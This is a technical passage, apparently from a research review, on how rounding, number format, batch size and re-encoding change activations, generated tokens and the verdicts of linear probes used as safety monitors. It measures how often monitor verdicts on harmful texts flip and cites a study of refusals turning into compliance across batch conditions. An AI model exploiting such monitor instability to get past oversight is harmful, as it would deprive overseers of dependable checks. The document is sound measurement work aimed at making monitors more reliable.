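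Rounding noise tends to flip verdicts in both directions because it raises scores about as often as it lowers them. Near the threshold, about as many spam messages move above it as below it, and the same is true of normal messages. Larger noise can also flip verdicts on texts farther from the threshold, where most verdicts were correct, so more of the flips turn a correct verdict into a wrong one.

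Accuracy is likely to change little if verdicts flip between right and wrong with neither direction favored. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses a formula for paired comparisons that gives the standard deviation of the difference in accuracy as √(p/n), where p is the share of n verdicts that flip. For 20 flips in 1,000 messages, this is 0.45 percentage points, less than a quarter of the 2% flip rate.

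In Khatri's prompt results, 0.08 percent of verdicts flipped, and accuracy on the same texts changed by 0.04 percentage points on average. Kappa was 0.999. The flip rate was only twice the accuracy change because each comparison had so few flips that few could cancel each other out.

Cancellation is easier to see with quantization, which adds more noise. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When Shewale and colleagues quantized one reward model, 119 of its 2,985 decisions changed, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, and its accuracy went from 88.41 to 88.38 percent. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they were right on different questions.

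Many studies of probes report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, instead of accuracy. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, use it because accuracy needs a threshold, and no single threshold suits both kinds of probe they compare or carries over to new data. AUROC barely changed in Khatri's runs. But it doesn't measure how many verdicts flip either, because it uses no threshold, and a monitor needs one to decide which messages to block or escalate.

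### Harder tasks and stricter thresholds

Sentiment in film reviews and spam in text messages are easy to read from activations. At the prompt, Khatri's probes were right on about 85 to 87 percent of the reviews and 98 to 99 percent of the messages. His flip rates may not apply to a task where more scores lie near the threshold.

Switching Khan and Tiwari's encoder from fp32 to bf16 changed a much larger share of its decisions on unfamiliar questions than on texts like its training data. On the familiar texts, 4 percent of decisions had a margin below one, and the switch changed 0.2 percent of decisions. On multiple-choice questions from public benchmarks, where the model was close to guessing, 59 percent had a margin below one, and the switch changed 2.2 percent. The 0.2 percent figure rests on only three changed decisions, so the ratio between the two rates is uncertain.

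Safety probes often face such a shift. Bajwa and Poesio train probes for deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, and test them mainly on data that differs from the training data. For example, they train one probe on synthetic single messages about high- and low-stakes situations and test it on real conversations with several turns. Even if the noise stayed the same, the flip rate could rise because more of the new texts' scores might fall near the threshold.

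The choice of threshold also matters. Almost all traffic is harmless, so a monitor for rare misuse needs a low false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Keeping this rate low moves the threshold away from the midpoint between the classes.

In the earlier example, the average scores of the two classes were four standard deviations apart. On a harder task, they might be only two apart. A threshold set for a 1 percent false-positive rate would then be 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score and 0.33 above the average harmful score. The monitor would catch 37 percent of harmful texts, and the threshold would be near the middle of their scores, where the density is highest.

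With the same noise as in the 0.19 percent example, the results are:

| Task and threshold | Harmful texts that flip | Harmless texts that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Easier task, threshold midway | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| Harder task, 1% false positives | 1.35% | 0.095% |

If nearly all traffic is harmless, the overall flip rate on the harder task is about 0.1 percent, lower than on the easier one. But the monitor's verdict changes on about one in 74 harmful texts. The overall rate can therefore be low even when the monitor is unstable on the texts it is meant to catch, so flips should be counted separately for each class.

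Khatri reports that the share of positives caught at a 1 percent false-positive rate changed by at most 0.34 percentage points. This evidence is useful but limited, because opposite flips can cancel in a net figure and 1 percent of the negatives in either test set is at most ten texts. Researchers also usually choose a new threshold for each run when they compute this measure, whereas a deployed monitor keeps the same threshold. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive than his.

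### Other conditions the results depend on

The noise can be larger than in Khatri's runs. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) compared a bf16 run on an Apple GPU with an fp32 run on a CPU. For one prompt, the cosine similarity of the last token's activations fell to 0.9757 at the worst layer. If both vectors had the same length, the relative distance between them would be about 22 percent, roughly twenty times what Khatri typically found. An fp32 run on the same GPU matched the CPU to six decimal places. One prompt is too little to generalize from, but the researchers switched to fp32 for the whole study.

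Khatri's batches were also more uniform than those on a busy server. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) comes closer to server conditions. It compared runs of two decision models before and after a server restart, with 16 requests in progress at a time, so its comparisons include changes in how requests were batched. According to Khan and Tiwari, differences in serving software, restarts and batching changed up to 0.92 percent of decisions in that study. This is more than six times Khatri's bf16 rate, but it includes the effects of software changes and concerns the models' own answers, not probes.

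Khatri trained each probe only once. Repeating the whole procedure with the same random seed gave the same accuracy every time, which shows that the probe code added no noise, but not how much a different seed would change the results. A change of 0.47 points from a new configuration would be within the usual variation if retraining a probe typically moved its accuracy by a full point, but well outside it if retraining typically moved accuracy by 0.05 points.

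Little other work supports this finding. According to Khatri, *Do all LLMs know when they're being harmful?*, an August 2026 study he wrote with Dun Li Chan, also found that batch size leaves prompt activations largely unchanged. The two studies share an author, so this is not an independent replication.

### When the two classes run in different batches

The noise discussed so far is unrelated to the correct label, but a careless experimental design can link the two. Suppose a researcher extracts activations for all harmful prompts at batch size 16 and for all harmless prompts at batch size 4. A probe could then score well partly by detecting rounding differences between the two batch sizes.

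Khatri's experiments don't test this, because each run processed all texts in the same configuration. The rest of the argument is untested reasoning about what could happen.

A probe could use the difference only if texts processed in the same way share part of their error. Errors that vary randomly from text to text don't help it classify new texts, but a shared offset moves the average activations of the two classes apart. One of Bajwa and Poesio's methods sets w to the difference between these averages, so the offset would become part of the probe. With 1,000 texts per class, averaging shrinks the random errors by a factor of about 32 but leaves the offset unchanged.

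A small offset would be enough. Suppose it has length 0.5, half the noise in the earlier example, and lies in a direction where texts otherwise differ by a standard deviation of 0.1. The classes would then be five standard deviations apart, and a probe could separate them with more than 99 percent accuracy without using any information about harm. A held-out test set would not reveal the problem if the researcher had extracted its activations in the same two jobs. In deployment, harmful and harmless messages share batches, so the probe would lose this part of its accuracy.

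The activation distances don't rule out such an offset. Khatri found roughly equal distances between all three batch sizes, which suggests that each adds its own error, but three fixed offsets of equal length at right angles to each other would also give equal distances. CKA subtracts each run's average activation, so it cannot detect an offset either. A large offset from batch size alone still seems unlikely, since rounding to the nearest value produces errors of both signs.

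Padding is a more plausible source of trouble because the classes often differ in length. In one pair of training texts from Bajwa and Poesio, the high-stakes version has 55 tokens and the low-stakes version has 50. Software that sorts texts by length to reduce padding would tend to put such classes in different batches. If the mask is wrong or the positions are shifted, the resulting difference could be systematic and much larger than rounding noise.

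*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect malicious prompts learned superficial patterns in the text instead of its harmfulness. These shortcuts came from the wording, not the numerics, but training does not exclude a pattern just because the software produced it.

Researchers can remove the link between class and configuration by mixing the classes at random before forming batches and using one format and one padded length for both. To check activations that already exist, they can run a sample of the same texts in both configurations and train a probe to tell the configurations apart. If that probe does no better than chance on new texts, a probe of the same type is unlikely to have used the difference.

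## Activations of generated text, where rounding can change the tokens

Two runs on the same prompt have processed the same text up to the last prompt token, so their activations there differ only by rounding. Many experiments and monitors instead use activations from the tokens a model generates. Rounding can change which tokens are generated, and the activations can then differ by far more than a rounding error.

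### How a near-tie changes the text

To choose a token, the model takes its last activation h, after a final normalization, and multiplies it by one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, zᵥ = uᵥ·h. Greedy decoding, also called decoding at temperature 0, picks the token with the largest logit. The top token's lead over the runner-up is

z₁ − z₂ = (u₁ − u₂)·h

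This difference has the form of a linear probe's score, with u₁ − u₂ as the weights and zero as the threshold. If rounding pushes it below zero, the runner-up becomes the top-scoring token.

A model running in bf16 usually rounds the logits too. Suppose two tokens have logits of 20.05 and 20.08. Neighboring bf16 values are 0.125 apart in this range, so the software stores 20 and 20.125, and the second token has the higher logit. In another batch, the first logit is 20.07 before rounding, so it is also stored as 20.125. The tokens are now tied, and software that breaks ties by choosing the lower token number may pick the first.

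Yuan and colleagues give an example from two runs on the same question. In the first run, the model assigned a probability of 49.75 percent to "know" and 43.91 percent to "have". In the second, "have" led with 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent for "know". The lead in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of about 0.125, which is one bf16 step if the logits are between 16 and 32.

Du and colleagues measured these leads by running TinyLlama on 100 math problems in bf16 and in fp16. The two answers differed on 59 problems, and in 30 of those the lead was exactly zero at the first token that differed. For problems with identical answers, the median lead at a matched step was 5.9, more than 200 times the typical change in a logit (0.026). The error built up in the layers below was no larger where the token flipped than where it didn't, so the small lead explains the flips. This experiment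 changed the number format, not the batch size, but any small change in the logits can change which token wins a near-tie.

Rounding can also change the tokens under random sampling. Even with the same random numbers, two runs can pick different tokens if a draw falls close to the boundary between two tokens' probability ranges.

### How often the text changes

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B-A22B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Most of the 80 texts must have diverged later, among the 992.

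A researcher could directly compare activations from these runs up to the word "in". At token 500, most comparisons would be between activations from different sentences.

In June 2025, Yuan and colleagues published the most detailed study of how this affects answers, though the models they used are now old. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They ran the models in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. For one of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, more than 90 percent of the answers to MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, differed somewhere between configurations in bf16, compared with 2.2 percent in fp32.

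The figure usually quoted from the study, a variation of up to 9 percent in accuracy, is the standard deviation over the 12 configurations for the same model on AIME'24. That competition has only 30 problems, so the figure amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500 the standard deviation was 1.04 percentage points in bf16 and 0.12 in fp32. The other reasoning model varied more in fp16 than in bf16 on AIME'24, which also suggests that 30 problems are too few to rank the formats. The configurations mix GPU types, GPU counts and batch sizes, so the spread is not an estimate of the effect of batch size alone.

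Answer length varied more clearly. In bf16, the length of the first model's answer to the same AIME problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens, with answers limited to 32,768 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, the average standard deviation was about 210 tokens. The last token of a reasoning model's answer, where a researcher may read activations, may therefore be at positions thousands of tokens apart in two runs.

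However, texts with different tokens often mean the same thing. When Du and colleagues switched Qwen2.5-3B between bf16 and fp16 on programming tasks, only 26 percent of the programs were identical token by token, but 98 percent gave the same test result. On math problems, though, in 19 percent of cases the same switch changed whether the final answer was correct.

For safety, it matters whether a model that refuses a harmful request in one batch complies in another. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined only outputs, mostly from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and fp16 weights. In the first of four studies, a new batch condition changed 0.51 percent of an automatic scorer's labels on safety prompts and 0.14 percent on ordinary questions. One reviewer then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real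 changes in behavior. The others were scorer errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. This lowers the rate to about 0.16 percent. With so few cases, however, sampling error alone means the share of real changes could be anywhere from 18 to 39 percent, and nobody checked the reviewer's judgments.

A larger study of 15 models found no general tendency for safety prompts to flip more often than others. Another test found no overall effect of which requests share a batch, but it could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, about thirty times the corrected rate. The clearest result comes from a test of 55 prompts chosen because their labels had flipped before. With standard kernels, 22 of them flipped again, and with batch-invariant kernels none did. This is good evidence that batch-dependent computation causes the flips, but the 22 in 55 doesn't measure how common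 they are, because the prompts were selected for flipping.

### Probe verdicts on generated tokens

Khatri generated 20 tokens with each model and compared the tokens and the probes' classifications between runs. In the table, "same tokens" means that two runs had the same token at each of the four positions he recorded.

| What differs between the runs | First token differs | Token 20 differs | Verdicts that flip at token 20, same tokens | Verdicts that flip at token 20, different tokens |
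|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size in fp32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no such texts |
| Batch size in fp16 | 0.36% | 3.6% | 0.04% | 15.8% |
| Batch size in bf16 | 2.05% | 25.1% | 0.28% | 13.2% |
| fp32 against fp16 | 0.36% | 4.7% | 0.03% | 13.3% |
| fp32 against bf16 | 2.57% | 31.7% | 0.24% | 12.9% |
| bf16 against fp16 | 2.85% | 29.7% | 0.26% | 12.5% |

Changing only the batch size in bf16 changed the first generated token for 2.1 percent of texts, and by token 20 the two runs had diverged for 25 percent. If the chance of diverging were the same at every token, it would be about 1.5 percent, and around three quarters of the texts would have diverged after 100 tokens. But the chance varies in real texts, and none of the 1,000 completions about Feynman diverged within 102 tokens, probably because one token was clearly the most likely at every step.

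Across all comparisons, 12.9 percent of verdicts at token 20 flipped in texts whose tokens had diverged, compared with 0.15 percent in texts whose tokens had matched. About a fifth of the texts had diverged, and they accounted for about 96 percent of the flips.

Khatri's results suggest that probes flip more often on texts that diverge because the text has changed, not because those texts were unusual and hard to classify to begin with. At the last prompt token, before the model had generated anything, the probes flipped on 0.11 percent of the texts that later diverged and on 0.07 percent of the others. The large gap appears only once the text has changed. The number format mainly affects how often the text changes and makes little difference to how often a probe flips on changed text.

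The rate of 0.15 percent for matching tokens is still twice the rate at the prompt. Some of these texts may have diverged and then matched again between the recorded positions, where Khatri could not detect it. The probes also have less margin on later tokens. On texts whose tokens matched, their accuracy fell from 94.6 percent at the prompt to 87.7 percent at token 20.

At token 20, 2.76 percent of verdicts changed, almost equally in both directions, so accuracy again changed much less, by 0.31 percentage points on average.

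In Khatri's tasks, the correct label depends only on the prompt, such as whether a film review is positive, so when the verdicts from two runs differ, one of them is wrong. But a monitor that judges the model's answer should give different verdicts if the model refuses in one run and complies in the other. Its flip rate on diverged texts therefore includes both errors and correct changes of verdict, and you can tell them apart only by reading the answers.

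At token 20, the relative L2 distance between the activations of two bf16 runs after block 3 was below about 3 percent for 74 percent of texts and between about 30 and 300 percent for 24 percent, with very few in between. At this early layer the activation mostly reflects the current token, so a distance above 10 percent is a good sign that the runs are on different tokens. This threshold can miss runs that have generated different text but happen to be on the same token. Median CKA was at least 0.995 in every comparison at the prompt, but it fell to 0.64 at token 20 when the batch size changed in bf16.

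In fp32, all tokens matched in all 5,610 comparisons for each model. The activations at the generated tokens were almost never bit-identical, but they typically differed by less than one part in a million. The generated text stays the same as long as the rounding noise is smaller than the gap between the top two token scores at every step.

### Why the model's choice is more fragile than the probe's

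At the last prompt token, changing the batch size in bf16 changed 0.14 percent of the probe's classifications and 2.1 percent of the model's next-token choices. The next-token choices therefore changed about 15 times as often, although both depend on the same activation.

Khatri attributes this to the margin, and the way probes and language models are trained supports that explanation. Training a probe pushes the scores of the two classes away from the threshold, whereas training a language model rewards it for matching how often each continuation occurs. If "know" and "have" are equally common after a certain sentence, the best possible prediction gives them equal probability. With a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, two continuations are about equally likely in many places.

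Extra rounding probably also contributes. Khatri's probes compute their scores in fp32 from the saved activations, whereas a bf16 model rounds its logits before comparing them. Du and colleagues recomputed the logits in fp32 whenever the top token's lead was below 0.001, about one token in a hundred. On one type of GPU, this increased the share of identical bf16 and fp16 answers by 22 to 36 percentage points. Recomputing no longer helped at batch sizes of 8 or more, where errors from earlier layers dominated.

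The factor of 15 is specific to these texts and probes. Khatri gave the models raw reviews and messages without a chat format, so many next tokens were plausible, and his classification tasks were easy. The gap would shrink with a harder classification task or a more predictable next token.

### Saving activations during decoding or re-encoding the text

A researcher can collect activations of generated text by saving them while the model generates, or by storing the tokens and later running the prompt and answer through the model in a single pass, which is called re-encoding. Both methods give the same activations in exact arithmetic, but the kernels group the additions differently, so rounding can make the activations differ.

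*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference in order to check whether a company that rents out a model really runs the one it advertises. The company saves part of the last layer's activations during generation, and a checker re-encodes the text and compares the resulting activations with the saved ones. The method requires knowing how far the two sets differ when the company does run the advertised model.

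They first compared the exponents of the bf16 values at the 2,048th generated token of 2,000 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The exponents matched for 91.5 percent of all coordinates and for 99.5 percent of the 128 largest in each activation. A difference of one can be harmless, because a single rounding step from just below 2 to 2 changes the exponent. But for 0.2 percent of all coordinates, the exponents differed by 100 or more. The researchers attribute these differences to large numbers canceling and leaving zero or almost zero in one of the runs.

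In a second test, *TOPLOC* ran three models in bf16 and compared the 128 largest coordinates every 32 tokens, counting only those whose exponents matched. The median difference was at most two bf16 steps when both passes ran on an A100, and at most four across all combinations of GPUs and attention kernels. The differences grew only moderately with the length of the answer. Changing the batch size moved Khatri's typical coordinate by three or four steps, so re-encoding seems to add about as much noise. The comparison is rough, since *TOPLOC* covers only the last layer and large coordinates tend to have smaller relative errors.

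Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. The smallest change tested, a short instruction to always praise tacos, altered at least 67 of the 128 exponents, compared with at most 28 from numerics alone.

Re-encoding in fp32 is more accurate than in bf16, but it does not recover the activations the model had when it generated the text in bf16. When Ong and colleagues tried this, the median difference was always at least a third of a bf16 step. With fp32 in both passes, the median difference was at most 48 fp32 steps, which is less than a thousandth of a bf16 step.

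The noise can also change the tokens a model generates. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) generated answers to math problems with three models in fp16, once with the usual key-value cache and once recomputing the whole text for every new token. With greedy decoding, every pair of answers differed somewhere within 128 tokens. In fp32 no token changed, which points to rounding as the cause. The fp16 rate is surprisingly high, because if Khatri's fp16 texts had continued to split at the same pace, only about 21 percent would have split within 128 tokens. The two studies used different models, prompts and kernels, so it isn't clear which of these explains the gap.

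Activations saved during decoding are the right choice for studying what a live monitor would have read or what the model's state was when it chose each token. Re-encoding is the right choice for studying how the model represents a given text. It is also better for comparing several answers, since they can all be run with the same batch size and padding, and it is the only option for text the model did not write. A study that compares a model's answers with human ones should re-encode both, so that the two classes don't differ in how their activations were collected.

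Khatri recommends re-encoding generated text as one way to make monitors of it more stable. If the second pass always runs in the same configuration, the monitor's verdict on a given text is reproducible. But re-encoding can't undo a changed token, and changed tokens account for nearly all the flips he found. Only decoding that gives the same tokens in every batch would remove those flips. No study has yet trained a probe on activations saved during decoding and tested it on re-encoded ones, or the other way round.

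Re-encoding also lets a researcher separate the two effects. Let x_A and x_B be the texts generated in configurations A and B, and let a_A(x) be the activation that configuration A gives for text x. Then

a_A(x_A) − a_B(x_B) = [a_A(x_A) − a_B(x_A)] + [a_B(x_A) − a_B(x_B)]

The first bracket is the effect of rounding when the text is fixed, and the second is the effect of the change in text. Measuring both takes one extra pass of configuration B over the text that A generated.

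Re-encoding a generated text requires its token ids, the numbers that identify each token in the vocabulary. Khatri had not stored them. He could reconstruct the tokens at the four recorded positions by finding the largest saved logit at each, which works only for greedy decoding. The tokens in between are lost, so he can't tell exactly where two runs split, and nobody can re-encode his generated texts.

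Saving the answer as text is not enough to reproduce its activations, because the same string can correspond to several token sequences. A model might generate "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the tokenizer encodes the saved word as a single token. Every later token then moves one position earlier, and the activations computed from the saved text no longer line up with those from generation.

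## Analyses that are more exposed than probes: small differences, thresholds and near-ties

A probe for an easy task has a wide margin, so 1 percent noise rarely changes its prediction. Other analyses are much more sensitive to noise. Subtracting two nearly equal activations removes the part they share but leaves the noise from both. When an analysis keeps only the largest few values, or only those above a threshold, a tiny shift near the cutoff can change which feature, expert or neighbor it selects.

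### Subtracting nearly equal activations

Suppose an experiment adds two activations and subtracts two others, where each has length 100 and an independent error of 1 percent, or length 1. Independent errors are almost perpendicular in thousands of dimensions, so the error of the result has length of about √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2. For a difference between two activations, it is about 1.4. An error of 2 is tolerable if the true result has length 20, but it is twice as long as a true result of length 1.

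The measured length does not reveal this problem. If the true effect has length D and the perpendicular noise has length 2, the measured length is √(D² + 4). A true effect of 1 then measures 2.24, an effect of 0.5 measures 2.06, and no effect measures 2. These values are so close that they could be mistaken for a stable property of the model.

Averaging over prompts reduces the noise only if the researcher averages the vectors before measuring the length. With 100 prompts, averaging the vectors first reduces independent noise from 2 to 0.2, while averaging the lengths leaves it at 2. A steering vector, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behavior, is often the average difference between two large sets of prompts, so rounding should affect it little. Rounding can have a larger effect on a difference computed for a single prompt, where there is no averaging to reduce the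 noise.

Activation patching usually measures the difference between the outputs of a patched and an unpatched run. If both runs have the same batch shape and use the same kernels, they make identical rounding errors up to the patch, and those errors cancel. After the patch the inputs differ, so the errors differ too. A patch that moves a logit by 0.02 would be hard to tell from noise in TinyLlama, where Du and colleagues found a typical change of 0.026 from switching between bf16 and fp16.

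Researchers often run the original prompt alone and then many patched versions together in one batch. The comparison then includes the effect of batch size. A patch that replaces an activation with itself should change nothing, so adding one to the batch measures this effect.

### A merging study that measured mostly rounding

*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) describes a case from model merging in which rounding made up most of a measured quantity. Fine-tuning a model on a task changes its weights, and merging adds the changes from several tasks to the same base model. The merged model sometimes performs badly, and researchers try to find out why by measuring how the tasks interfere inside it.

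Zhu fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on six tasks, including math, code and safety, and ran each prompt through four versions of the model: the base model, one with task A, one with task B, and one with both. If h is the residual stream at the last prompt token, the interaction between the tasks is

I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_base

The four-way difference is zero if the effects of the two tasks add up. To measure how much interaction a single block creates, Zhu gave all four versions of the block the same input and took the four-way difference of their outputs. The paper calls this quantity G.

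Rounding can create an interaction where none exists. Suppose a coordinate is 1.0 in the base model and each of two tasks adds 0.003, so the exact four-way difference is zero. Between 1 and 2, bf16 values are 0.0078 apart. With one task the coordinate is 1.003, which rounds to 1.0, and with both it is 1.006, which rounds to 1.0078. The four-way difference in bf16 is therefore 0.0078, more than twice the effect of either task.

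Zhu measured G in bf16 under 1,296 conditions (two pairs of tasks, six sets of prompts, three training seeds and 36 merging strengths). A summary of G over all layers stayed between 0.0101 and 0.0116, even though one pair of tasks interfered about twice as much as the other in the model's output. Taken at face value, these results suggest that every merge creates the same amount of interaction inside the blocks.

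Zhu recorded a 55 percent chance that the bf16 values of G were a real signal, then recomputed G on the same inputs with the blocks in fp32. G shrank to between 14 and 23 percent of its bf16 size, and Zhu concludes that 75 to 90 percent of the original estimate was rounding error. G had looked constant because this error hardly depends on the task.

The directions of the vectors support this explanation. If a bf16 estimate is the true vector plus perpendicular noise, the cosine similarity between the two equals the true vector's length divided by the estimate's length. For the code and safety pair, the median ratio was 0.230 and the median cosine was 0.239. For code and math, they were 0.136 and 0.152. Because the squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add, rounding would account for about 95 percent of the bf16 estimate's squared length for the first pair and 98 percent for the second.

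The summary of G varied by a factor of 3.4 in fp32 but only 1.15 in bf16. In fp32, it was 1.8 to 1.9 times as large for code and safety as for code and math, and 1.7 to 1.8 times as large with an instruction template around the prompt as without one.

Zhu writes that comparisons between paired conditions still hold because the rounding floor is the same in both and cancels. The signs of the differences did hold, since bf16 had already shown a larger G for code and safety, and for prompts in a template. The sizes of the differences are less reliable, because a floor that is perpendicular to the signal does not cancel when a researcher subtracts lengths. For example, with a floor of 10 and true lengths of 2.5 and 1.35, the measured lengths are 10.31 and 10.09, so the measured difference is 0.22, about a fifth of the true 1.15. The ratio between the two pairs was similarly muted in the study,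 at 1.02 to 1.15 in bf16.

Repeating such a study on another model in the same number format may repeat the error. Zhu predicted that G would also stay within a narrow band in Llama-3.2-1B, and in bf16 it varied by a factor of only 1.2. That counted as a successful replication, but a rounding floor in the second model would have given the same result.

The main causal experiments don't depend on the bf16 estimates, because Zhu ran them in fp32. They show that removing the interaction from a badly degraded merged model does not restore its performance.

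### Why two safeguards missed the error

Zhu built two numerical checks into the study before collecting the data. One, the determinism null, loads the same model into all four positions and runs it four times. The four-way difference must be exactly zero, and it was in all 1,296 conditions. This rules out random variation between runs and mistakes in how the code pairs them. The check doesn't measure accuracy, because four identical runs make identical rounding errors, which cancel.

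The other check, the propagated ULP floor, estimates how much noise the number format adds. A ULP is the gap between neighboring representable values, and a stored value could differ from the exact one by up to half a ULP. Zhu therefore shifts the coordinates of the four stored activations up or down by half a ULP, recomputes the four-way difference and records how much it changes. Zhu treats any layer where the signal is smaller than this floor as unreadable. At the main setting, the signal was at least 10 times the floor, and typically 38 times.

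The check has to be computed in a finer format than the values it shifts. When Zhu applied half-ULP shifts to fp32 values in fp32, every result rounded back to the original value, so the estimated noise floor was zero. In 64-bit arithmetic, the shifts are not rounded away.

Both checks passed although most of G was rounding error, probably because the ULP floor covers only the last rounding, when the software stores the activations. Only recomputing the block in fp32 also accounted for the rounding of the weights and of the intermediate results inside the block.

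Another check, halving the step size, did catch an error in bf16. Zhu estimated how the interaction changes with the strength of the two tasks by changing each strength by a small step ε and dividing the four-way difference by ε². Rounding noise of size n in that difference puts the estimate off by n/ε², so halving ε quadruples the error, while an accurate estimate should barely change. The bf16 estimate failed this test and was about 50 times the true value, so Zhu moved the calculation to fp32.

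### Patches that the format rounds away

Rounding can also weaken, strengthen or remove an intervention. Between 64 and 128, bf16 values are 0.5 apart. If a patch lowers a coordinate from 100 to 99.8, the software stores 100 and the patch has no effect on that coordinate. If the patch lowers it to 99.7, the software stores 99.5, and the patch is stronger than intended.

This mainly affects experiments that vary the strength of a patch or a steering vector. Zhu removed the interaction at several strengths and counted a patch as not applied if the rounding error of the patched activation exceeded 30 percent of the patch's length. To avoid the problem, Zhu ran all these experiments in fp32 with TF32 turned off, and the error never exceeded that limit.

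By a rough estimate, rounding an activation to bf16 once changes it by about 0.15 percent of its length, so a patch must be at least 0.5 percent of that length to satisfy the rule. In an early layer, removing the whole interaction moved Zhu's activations by as little as 1.5 percent. Half a dose would move them by 0.75 percent and satisfy the rule, but a quarter dose would move them by less than 0.4 percent and fail. The estimate is less reliable if a few very large coordinates dominate the activation, because the gaps between bf16 values are widest at large magnitudes.

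Rounding to bf16 can erase a weak patch, so the output stays the same at low patch strengths and then suddenly starts to change as the strength increases. This can look like a threshold in the model, although the model may respond smoothly to any patch that bf16 can represent.

### Logits with a large shared offset

A model's probabilities depend only on the differences between its logits. In exact arithmetic, adding any constant c to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(c).

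In bf16, a large offset shared by all the logits can erase small differences between them. Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, ran Pythia-70M, a small open language model, on about 253,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. The model's median logit was 1,061, where neighboring bf16 values are 8 apart, while the top two logits typically differed by only 0.73. Rounding therefore often gave several of the top candidate tokens the same logit.

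The following example has three tokens with logits in this range:

| Token | Exact logit | Exact probability | Logit in bf16 | Probability from bf16 logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,061.4 | 65.0% | 1,064 | 50.0% |
| B | 1,060.7 | 32.3% | 1,064 | 50.0% |
| C | 1,058.2 | 2.7% | 1,056 | 0.02% |

Rounding turns A's lead over B into a tie and makes C more than a hundred times less likely. No logit changes by more than a third of a percent, so the relative error would look harmless.

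The model's loss, the average negative log probability it gives the correct next token, rose from 4.55 nats in fp32 to 6.68 in bf16. The geometric mean probability of the correct token therefore fell from about 1.1 percent to 0.13 percent. Salishev and colleagues attribute 1.7 of the additional 2.1 nats to the output projection, the matrix product that computes the logits, and the other 0.4 to attention. When they kept the weights in bf16 but did the arithmetic in fp32, the loss was 4.56, so almost all of the increase came from rounding during the computation. Converting the finished logits to fp32 would not undo that rounding.

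Many interpretability experiments measure the logit difference between a correct and an incorrect answer. For Pythia-70M in bf16, this difference is usually a multiple of 8. A patch that really changes it by 1 will leave the measured difference unchanged on most prompts and appear to change it by 8 on a few. In a model whose logits are around 20, the steps are 0.125, which is small enough for measuring large effects but too coarse for ranking many small ones.

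Bf16 rounding can also distort logit lens results. The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and output projection to an activation from an earlier layer, to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. If the projection adds a large offset to the logits, rounding them can create ties or put the wrong token on top, even when the activation is only slightly noisy. Computing the projection in fp32 from the saved activation avoids this rounding.

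Subtracting the offset before rounding also works. If uᵥ is the output vector for token v and ū is the average of these vectors over the vocabulary, then

(u₁ − ū)·h − (u₂ − ū)·h = u₁·h − u₂·h

Subtracting ū from every uᵥ doesn't change any logit differences in exact arithmetic, but it centers the logits on zero, where bf16 values are much closer together.

Pythia-70M is an extreme case. An image classifier tested in the same paper lost no accuracy in bf16, and an image-upscaling model lost almost no quality. A researcher can check whether a language model has this problem by comparing its median logit with the typical gap between its top two logits.

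### When the order of subtraction matters

The same paper has a second example of cancellation. The software for some AI chips cannot run a matrix product of two activations on the chip, although attention needs it. Salishev and colleagues therefore test models that compute each product from squares instead:

ab = ½[(a + b)² − a² − b²]

The identity ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²)/2 is exact, but it computes a small number from large ones. With a = 0.1 and b = 10, the product is 1. In bf16, the sum 10.1 rounds to 10.125, and its square rounds to 102.5. Subtracting a² changes nothing after rounding, subtracting 100 leaves 2.5, and half of that is 1.25, which is 25 percent too large.

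In the image classifier, attention sums many such products. The squares added up to 543 times the size of the result. When the software summed the squares, rounded the sums and then subtracted them, the average error was 57 percent. Subtracting the nearly equal squares before summing reduced the error to 14 percent. Scaling a and b to similar sizes beforehand reduced it further, to 2.7 percent. In the small example, scaling turns 0.1 and 10 into 1 and 1, and the formula gives exactly 1.

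A similar choice arises when interpretability code compares two conditions over many prompts. The code can average each condition and subtract the averages, or subtract prompt by prompt and average the differences. The results are equal in exact arithmetic, but in bf16 the second method is more accurate when the values are large and the differences small, because it never stores a large average.

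### Sparse autoencoder features near the cutoff

To choose its active features, a sparse autoencoder first computes one number for every feature, usually a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Delisle and Tan use k = 64 and a dictionary with four times as many features as the activation has coordinates, which makes 16,384 features for Llama-3.1-8B. A JumpReLU autoencoder instead gives each feature its own learned threshold θ:

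JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

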